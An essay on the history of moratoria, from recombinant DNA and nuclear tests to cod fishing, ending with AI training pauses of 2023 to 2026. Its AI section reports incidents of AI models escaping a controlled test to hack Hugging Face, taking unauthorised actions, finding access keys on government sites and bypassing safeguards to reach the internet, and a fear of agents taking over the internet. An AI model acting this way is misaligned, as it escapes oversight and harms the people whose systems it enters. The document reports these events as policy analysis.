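A pause on training is harder to get around, because nobody can store computing time. A chip that sits idle today can't do two days' work tomorrow. A company also can't save this month's unused electricity to train a large model later, though it can sign a contract that guarantees it power next year.

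A trained model is a file that preserves the result of all the computing that went into it. A company that finishes a model the day before a pause on training can keep using it during the pause, including for research if the rules allow. Companies would therefore rush to finish models before the pause, or at least to start training them if the pause exempted training already under way.

Suppose a government announces that it will stop all pretraining for 90 days, starting in 60 days. Companies couldn't get many more chips in that time, so they would have to take them from other work, such as serving customers. If they increased the computing power for pretraining by half, they would do an extra 30 days' worth of pretraining before the pause. That is a third of what the pause would stop, and they could catch up further afterwards using chips that had accumulated in the meantime. Companies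 racing to finish might also do less testing, which would work against a pause meant to improve safety.

Shorter notice would reduce the rush. A government could also exempt only training that had begun before the announcement, so that companies would gain nothing by starting new runs before the pause took effect. Officials would then need reliable records of when each run began, and the power to stop any later runs on the first day of the pause. Otherwise companies might behave like the Massachusetts gun dealers. Keeping a planned pause secret is also difficult when a parliament has to debate it, and harder when several countries have to negotiate it. Even a pause that starts without warning can give people time to prepare for its end, as governments did during the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

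A wait that applies to each act separately avoids most of these problems once it is in force. If Anthropic finishes training a model sooner, its 14-day wait starts sooner. The company could still plan around the wait by scheduling other work for those two weeks, and lose little time.

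## Moratoria on research, weapons tests, fishing and facial recognition

Researchers can compare states with and without a waiting period for handguns, but a moratorium on a whole field usually leaves no comparison group because it stops everyone at once. The evidence on large moratoria is therefore mostly historical. For each one, we can ask what stopped and for how long, what work people were supposed to do in the meantime, what happened when the time was up, and what would probably have happened without the moratorium.

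### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments they considered most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Most other recombinant DNA work could continue.

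The halt had no end date. Berg and colleagues wanted it to last until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and reached "some resolution of the outstanding questions". To meet this vague condition, they called for an international conference to assess the hazards and for procedures to contain them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

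About 150 scientists met for that purpose at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the danger. These included physical precautions, such as sealed laboratories with filtered air, and biological ones, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

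The halt changed how scientists did the experiments but hardly delayed the field. By 1978, researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. NIH relaxed the guidelines as experience accumulated and the feared accidents didn't happen, but it kept the basic system. The agency did not publish a draft policy to replace the guidelines until August 2026, nearly 50 years after introducing them (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

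Some rules would probably have come without the moratorium, since scientists had publicly warned of the hazards in 1973. But those rules would have come after laboratories had developed their own practices. No one knows whether the rules prevented any accidents, because the hazards turned out to be smaller than many people had feared.

According to the National Library of Medicine, scientists universally observed the moratorium, though many protested. They had unusually good reasons to comply. Few laboratories could do the work, several leading researchers had signed the letter, and a conference was already planned. Many scientists also preferred writing their own rules to having Congress write them.

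Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held a three-month pause that lasted seven months and produced both a considered judgement and a rule. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on the riskier experiments, and it set up a board of residents to study them. The members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil company, but nobody who worked with recombinant DNA. They spent over 100 hours on the question, and the council extended the pause by another three months. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond NIH's, which the council made law in February.

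### Bird flu

By 2011, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Madison, Wisconsin, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared an accident or a terrorist copying the method. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and other organisations discuss the risks, but they put nobody in charge of producing a rule.

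Sixty days proved too short, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in mid-February recommended a longer halt. On 29 March, nine days after the 60 days ran out, the US government published a policy for reviewing this kind of research, but no one resumed work. The researchers declared the moratorium over in January 2013, a year after it began, but only for countries that had decided on what terms to allow the work. American-funded scientists waited a few weeks longer for their government to say which experiments it would pay for.

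American officials probably didn't need the moratorium to act. They were already under pressure over whether journals should publish the two ferret studies, and a federal advisory board had proposed oversight of such research in 2007. Both studies appeared in full in mid-2012, so the moratorium didn't keep the method secret, but it did stop follow-up experiments while governments wrote the rules. When it ended, the researchers resumed similar work, and in August 2013 some of them announced plans for experiments on another bird flu virus, H7N9.

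### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Experiments like those on H5N1 are often called gain-of-function research, because they give a virus or bacterium a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air. In the summer of 2014, safety lapses at American government laboratories renewed concern about this research. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up in a storage room. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists who already had such funding to stop their experiments voluntarily.

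This was a conditional pause, to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials had the National Academies, which advise the government on science, hold public meetings. NIH paid a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, more than $1 million for a study of risks and benefits, over 1,000 pages long, which the federal advisory board used to write recommendations.

A draft of the study was available 14 months after the pause began, and the board finished its recommendations after 19 months. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, so half of the pause came after the experts had delivered their advice. A new president took office during that half, but officials had also set themselves no deadline.

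The deliberation did narrow the restrictions. The pause initially covered 21 NIH projects, but the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review. NIH let about half of the 21 projects continue before the pause ended. Under the new rules, a panel reviewed proposals for work that might create a virus capable of causing a pandemic. In 2018 it approved work by both Kawaoka and Fouchier, so their postponed experiments went ahead with more scrutiny. No one can say how many other scientists had changed topics or chosen not to propose experiments that would need the panel's approval.

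### The 2025 order and its deadlines

The United States stopped such research again in May 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until officials had completed a new policy. This time officials had deadlines, but they missed them.

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
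|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | White House issued them on 5 November 2026 |
| New policy on dangerous research | 2 September 2025 | Policy dated 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | The July 2026 policy left further action to a working group |

The research policy took 441 days instead of 120. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before losing that job in August 2025, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for missing the deadline. This is only one insider's opinion, but it suggests that officials weren't waiting for evidence. The DNA screening rules came 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and won't be fully in force until October 2027.

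The suspension continues even though the policy is complete. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it lasts until the funding agencies have issued guidance and set up an independent body to review proposals. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives the agencies 90 days to set up the review body (until 18 October 2026) and 120 days to issue the guidance (until 17 November 2026). Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance, or until mid-January 2027. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance. The same list shows that NIH can act quickly, as it published its instructions on DNA screening eight days after the White House issued the rules.

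The exit rule helps explain the delay. When officials miss a deadline, the suspension continues and the scientists suffer the consequences. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted more than 40 grants that NIH suspended in 2025, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, and another 172 that it flagged for possible suspension. Those scientists may lose staff and experiments while they wait, but they can't write the guidance themselves. Officials would face more pressure if the suspension lapsed when they missed the deadline, but dangerous experiments could then restart just because an office was slow.

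The new policy goes beyond a pause by banning federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists whose work might meet the definition must undergo a review, which should take up to 90 days. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with ones based on what an experiment could lead to. Microbiologists think the policy goes too far. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American professional society for microbiologists, which warns that the broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks.

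We should judge the suspension against the policy it replaced, the previous administration's stricter oversight rules. Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump's order, and universities had prepared for them. Without the suspension, many of the halted projects would probably have continued under those rules. Laboratories without federal money could continue despite the suspension.

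### Two nuclear test moratoria

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The United States could renew the halt each year if the talks made progress. Britain joined, and the Soviet Union stopped after two final tests in early November. Both superpowers had rushed to test before the halt, and the United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline.

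| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The negotiators were trying to design a system of monitoring stations and inspections that could distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. New data from the last American tests showed that this was harder than experts had thought, so the Americans wanted more inspections on Soviet territory, which the Soviet government saw as spying. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. After that, the moratorium depended only on each side's restraint. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

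At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests, and it began the next day. Over about two months it exploded more than 50 devices, including the most powerful bomb in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been working on it during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it needed until April 1962 to begin its main atmospheric series.

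The test totals are compatible with almost any estimate of how many tests the moratorium prevented, including that it prevented none and only moved them. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 355 tests from 1958 to 1962. At the 1957 rate of 48 a year, they would have carried out 240, which would suggest that the moratorium added 115. At the 1958 rate of 111 a year, they would have carried out 555, which would suggest that it prevented 200. The 1957 rate is probably too low, because both programmes were growing, and the 1958 rate is too high, because it includes the rush to test before the moratorium began.

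The Geneva talks may have been more useful than the moratorium itself. Negotiators used what they had learned there in 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban left out underground tests, which the three countries had failed to agree on how to inspect. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, so a treaty might have followed even without the moratorium.

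The American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992 was much more successful. Congress banned tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. Unusually, the law also restricted testing after the pause. It allowed at most 15 more tests, mainly to check safety and reliability, and banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. It required the president to plan for a permanent worldwide ban.

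President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the moratorium in July 1993 and kept it in place even after China tested a bomb that October. Meanwhile the government built up a programme to maintain its warheads without exploding them. Scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers, recreate some of the conditions with powerful lasers, and run experiments on plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. Each year the heads of the weapons laboratories report on whether the warheads still work and whether a test is needed to be sure. The main military reason for testing was doubt about old warheads, and this programme gave the government another way to address that doubt.

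The programme deserves only part of the credit, because a moratorium is much easier to extend when the people it restrains have less reason to resume. By 1992 the Cold War was over and the Soviet Union had dissolved. Moscow had stopped testing in 1991, and President George H. W. Bush had already planned to hold no more than six tests a year. In 1958, by contrast, both superpowers were developing new bombs and wanted to test them.

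The moratorium still isn't permanent. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never come into force. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to begin. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. By the end of 2025 the United States had gone 33 years without an explosive nuclear test, though Congress had originally planned a nine-month pause.

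### Northern cod

On 2 July 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery, off Newfoundland and Labrador, for two years. Catches had peaked at around 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1992 hardly any adult fish were left. The closure put about 19,000 fishers and fish-plant workers out of work at once, and thousands more later. The government paid them an income and offered retraining, while its scientists kept surveying the stock.

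Rebuilding the stock, the essential task of the two-year northern cod moratorium, depended on the fish rather than on people. Northern cod take about six years to mature, so fish that hatched in 1992 couldn't breed until about 1998, four years after the planned reopening. Officials were counting on young cod already in the sea, but most disappeared. When the two years were up, surveys found even fewer fish than at the start, and the government extended the closure indefinitely.

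The moratorium lasted until June 2024, when the government declared it over and set a catch limit of 18,000 tonnes, about 2% of the peak catch. The end date was partly a matter of definition. Small inshore fisheries had operated for many of those years, and in 2023 boats could already take about 13,000 tonnes. That year government scientists also revised their model of the stock and lowered the threshold below which they classed it as critical. The change may well have been good science, and by the new measure the stock had been above the threshold since 2016.

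The boats would have caught little if the fishery had stayed open, so the closure prevented much less fishing than the old catches suggest, though it probably did protect the remaining fish. Colder water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, may also have slowed the recovery, and waiting a set time could not have fixed either problem. The two-year date was a badly wrong forecast, but it did little biological harm because officials had yearly surveys and were willing to act on them. It harmed workers more, since many waited for a reopening that didn't come instead of training for another job.

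### Facial recognition

In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, Amazon began a one-year ban on police use of its facial recognition software. Researchers had found that such software made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Amazon said it hoped the year would give Congress time to make rules.

Congress passed no law. Members had introduced bills but didn't have to vote on them, and Amazon's halt put little pressure on them to do so. Police could still buy from Clearview AI, NEC and other companies, so they didn't need a new law to regain access to the technology. Amazon extended its halt in May 2021 "until further notice". The year produced no identifiable deliberation in Congress. The halt did let Amazon avoid selling a controversial product at a bad time, which the company may have wanted anyway.

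California banned police from using facial recognition with body cameras starting in January 2020. The bill's supporters had proposed a permanent ban but accepted three years to get it passed. The law commissioned no study and put nobody in charge of deciding what should come next. It lapsed on 1 January 2023. Later that year legislators introduced one bill to restore the ban and another to regulate police use of facial recognition, but neither became law.

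The ban stopped little existing use of facial recognition. When it passed, no police force in the state was using the technology with body cameras, and Axon, the largest maker of the cameras, had decided in 2019 not to offer it. The main practical effect was in the San Diego region, which shut down a system of phones and tablets that officers used to photograph and identify people, because the law covered those devices too. Axon's decision was also temporary, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of its cameras with facial recognition.

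In January 2020 the Lockport school district, near Buffalo, New York, switched on a facial recognition system to look for people it had barred from its schools. Parents and civil liberties groups objected. That December the state prohibited schools from buying or using such systems until 1 July 2022 or until the education commissioner approved them, whichever came later. The law also required the state's technology office to study the benefits and risks.

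The study came out in August 2023, more than a year after the moratorium's minimum end date. It found that the risks might outweigh the benefits. Facial recognition made more errors with some groups, including children and people of colour. A list of barred outsiders would also miss most school shooters, since about 70% of them had been current students. The next month, the commissioner banned facial recognition in schools but let districts decide whether to use other methods, such as fingerprints.

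Under California's exit rule, New York's ban would have lapsed 13 months before the study appeared. Lockport could then have switched its system back on, and the commissioner would have had to stop a system already in use. New York's rule would have kept California's ban in place until someone made a decision. But the cases also differ in other ways. Police unions have more political influence than companies selling cameras to schools, and parents are quick to object to the surveillance of children. New York might have banned the systems even without the study.

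### The cases side by side

| Pause | Planned length | Actual length | Work assigned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Until scientists assessed the hazards | 7 months for most experiments | International conference | Safety rules matched to the risk |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | 3 months | 7 months | Residents' review board | Local safety law |
| H5N1, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Discussion, with nobody in charge | Research resumed with more review |
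| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Until a new policy | 38 months | Risk study and advisory board | Review of the riskiest proposals |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | At least until a new policy | In force in mid-November 2026 | New policy, then guidance and a review body | Ban on funding the most dangerous work |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | 1 year, renewable | 34 months | Treaty talks | Burst of tests, then a partial ban in 1963 |
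| American nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | Over 33 years by the end of 2025 | Plan for a test ban, later a maintenance programme | No explosive tests by the end of 2025 |
| Northern cod, 1992 | 2 years | 32 years | Stock surveys and support for workers | Small fishery |
| Amazon, 2020 | 1 year | Indefinite since 2021 | None, in the hope that Congress would act | No federal law |
| California police cameras, 2020 | 3 years | 3 years | None | Ban lapsed |
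| New York schools, 2020 | At least 18 months | 33 months | State study | Permanent ban |

Seven of these pauses began with a fixed length. California's ended on time, and the other six overran, some by months and some by decades. People who announce a short pause evidently tend to underestimate how long the work will take, or choose a short one because a longer one would meet more resistance. Anyone affected by a short pause therefore has reason to doubt its end date, unless extending it would take a new law that opponents can block.

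In most of the pauses that led to a lasting rule, a particular body had a particular task. In Cambridge, a board had to give the council a report, and in New York, a technology office had to give the commissioner a study. The two facial recognition pauses without such a task produced nothing comparable. Assigned work isn't sufficient, however. Diplomats negotiated throughout the weapons test moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which still ended in the largest series of tests up to that time. Assigned work may not be necessary either, since American officials produced rules on bird flu research even though the scientists who stopped work had put nobody in charge.

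A longer pause doesn't seem to have produced much more deliberation. The Cambridge board reached its conclusions in about five months. The gain-of-function pause lasted more than five times as long as Cambridge's, but most of its second half went to turning finished advice into policy.

### How far the histories can be trusted

The table has only 11 cases, and they differ in almost every respect that might matter, involving scientists, superpowers, fishers and a software company. This makes it easy to find some feature that the successes share and the failures lack, even if it had nothing to do with the result. For example, a government that commissions a serious study probably cares more about the problem than one that doesn't, and might have made a rule even without the study.

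The cases are also famous, so they aren't a random sample of moratoria. Suppose that governments and scientists declare 100 moratoria, of which 20 lead to new rules and 80 lapse without any. If historians write about half of the first group but only one in 20 of the second, readers will find ten successes and four failures. Moratoria will seem to work 71% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Disasters, such as the Soviet tests of 1961, may also become famous more often, so we can't be sure whether the famous cases make moratoria look better or worse than they are.

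Whether a moratorium succeeded is also partly subjective. Someone who wanted rules in place before H5N1 research resumed would see that moratorium as a success, but someone who wanted the research to stop would see it as a failure.

The hundreds of recent local moratoria on data centres could provide much better evidence. They are similar but vary in length and in whether the council ordered a study, and most will never be well known. Once they expire, researchers could check which councils passed new zoning rules by the end date, which extended the halt and which let it lapse. They could also compare these communities with similar towns that narrowly voted a moratorium down.

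## AI pauses proposed and carried out, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed a call for a six-month pause in AI development, but no leading developer stopped. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training four times in about five months. Three of the four halts followed incidents in which the company's models did things nobody had asked them to do. All four were narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, and the companies themselves decided when to stop and resume.

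### The six-month letter of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using systems already on the market.

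The signatories also proposed work for the six months. Laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. Developers would help governments set up AI regulators, track the most capable systems and the largest collections of chips, and decide who was liable for harm. But the signatories didn't assign any of these tasks to a particular body.

The pause would probably have affected Google most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. Google announced the same month that it was training Gemini, and said in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, which the proposed pause would have allowed because they were weaker than GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the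 letter, announced a new AI company that month.

Some of the work the letter proposed began without a pause. The European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act in June 2023. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models before release, and four developers founded an industry body to share safety practices. China also issued rules for generative AI services. The letter probably caused little of this, because the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 and the success of ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians. The Act became law in August 2024, more than ten months after a six-month pause would have ended.

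Amodei wrote in September 2026 that pausing in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to solve the alignment problems of later models (how to make their behaviour match what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to the technical half of the proposed work but a weaker one to the legal half, since a parliament can set up a regulator before any dangerous model exists, though six months is unlikely to be enough time.

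Italy did suspend an AI service that spring, although over privacy. On 30 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used data, giving people a way to object and adding an age check. However, some Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, more Italians were using tools that bypass internet blocks.

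### Models held back or taken off the market

Companies have also delayed releasing models they had already trained. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that time. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei also cited a four-month hold on Anthropic's model Mythos when defending the company's record in October 2026.

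In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend sales of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the suspension lasted twenty days and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's best models too.

Such holds cost a company revenue but may hardly slow its research, since it can usually keep using the model in-house.

### Training halts after the Hugging Face breach

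In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI stopped some of its training in response, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 18 August 2026).

The two-week halt covered reinforcement learning that prepared models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives a second reason for caution. OpenAI had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a level of hacking ability defined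 in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI used the two-week halt to tighten security and change how it monitored and contained its models. It also assigned more computing power to studying how they reason and act, and said it would rewrite its safety rules. On 18 November it published a new safety framework covering a model's whole life, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). If this is the promised rewrite, it took three months and was finished long after the halt ended.

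Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and in mid-November it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The halt therefore postponed the release, as intended, and its value depends on how much the new safeguards reduced the risk.

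Anthropic halted some of its work that summer too, after disclosing in July that its own models had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly suspended its own tests. For several weeks it also stopped using the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September, and the pause was largely over when the public learned of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, noted that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

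On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Hours later it stopped training its latest models, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). In one incident, agents found keys that give software access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

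Lotz instead attributes the September halt to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. Both accounts may be right, because a halt can come soon after a disclosure without being caused by the disclosed incidents. The website incidents dated from the summer and may have happened before the August safeguards existed, so they do not necessarily show that those safeguards had failed.

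OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company set this condition itself and decided when it had met it, whereas in Italy a regulator had listed the changes OpenAI had to make. The halt reportedly lasted 11 days, and OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again.

### Calls for a slower pace

Between the first and last of these halts, the people building the models started asking publicly for ways to slow down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to stop. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes their statement. The group defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed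 in a particular country or worldwide.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to a headline in a roundup by The AI Daily Brief. Endorsing it was easy, since it committed neither company to slowing down, and OpenAI's response described pacing as something the world would need "at some point in the future". But Mowshowitz makes a good argument for asking early in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Unless companies and governments lay the groundwork for coordination before they need it, they may be unable to coordinate at all, or may have to do it by much worse means.

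Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that developers should slow down. One reason was that AI had been helping to build its successors much faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face breach, in which many OpenAI agents worked together on attacks unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and believed that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

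By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh, although Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had objected to a slowdown two days earlier. Most of the leading companies therefore supported slowing down together. The US government was best placed to make them do it, but two weeks later President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

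### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

Amodei then announced the measures Anthropic would take alone. Some news reports conflated several of these measures. For instance, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Anthropic hadn't yet begun pretraining that model.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
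|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next generation of models | Smaller-scale research and sales of current models | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | When the filters against misuse are good enough |
| Limit on one model's internal use | Full use of the model inside Anthropic | Testing and limited use | After more testing and stronger controls |
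| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | Other uses of the model, and research with older ones | After 14 days |

Amodei wrote that the delay had two main purposes, to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that contain everything it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, Amodei wrote. Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had so far reached.

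*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, where they will stay indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that they come from the teams that push the frontier forward. These reassignments may matter more than the delay, because a hundred engineers could do far more safety work in a year than in six weeks, and they would not be making models more capable during that year.

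*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months and stopped all work for six weeks, it would lose half its lead. But only pretraining has stopped, and the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two or three days, which its forecasters consider a slight underestimate. If that is roughly right, the pause gives the world little extra time and shortens Anthropic's lead only slightly.

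Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This is weak evidence about the cost of the delay, because rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had also circulated that weekend. The release pause reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) may hurt revenue sooner than the training delay, since it keeps finished products from customers.

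The 14-day wait has a narrower purpose. According to InfoQ, Amodei argues that even two weeks is enough to prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model before it takes part in the next round of research. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

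Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had earlier made a more definite promise to pause in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic would pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could put the safeguards in place. It committed to this conditional pause before anyone knew which model would trigger it or how inconvenient that would be.

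Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026, in the third version of the policy. Time magazine reported that the company would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company reasoned that stopping alone would do little good while less careful competitors carried on.

The new policy relies more on published goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goals the company has completed or substantially changed. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set this goal in February, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and completed it on 6 October. In November it said that its filters against misuse weren't yet good enough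 for new frontier models. Both can be true, because a better search for weaknesses can reveal more of them.

Missing a goal of this kind doesn't stop anything, whereas a missing safeguard was supposed to stop training under the 2023 policy. In November, Anthropic delayed training because its safeguards fell short, much as the old policy would have required. But this delay was voluntary, so the company could choose differently for the next model without breaking a promise.

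### Critics who want more

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will lead to an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. If each generation is delayed by 14 days and no progress happens in the meantime, humanity gains 84 days. Häggström calls these assumptions optimistic and suspects that six generations may be far too many. Amodei would presumably reply that the wait is also for studying each model, so its value depends on what people find. But the 14-day rule doesn't give them enough time to fix an alarming problem if the fix takes three months.

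Häggström wants Anthropic to stop completely, even if nobody else does. Supporters of this position call it SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, sets out the case against it. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. Then stopping alone makes matters worse, unless it persuades others to stop too. If a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and q is the probability that Anthropic's example brings one about, stopping is better when

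0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

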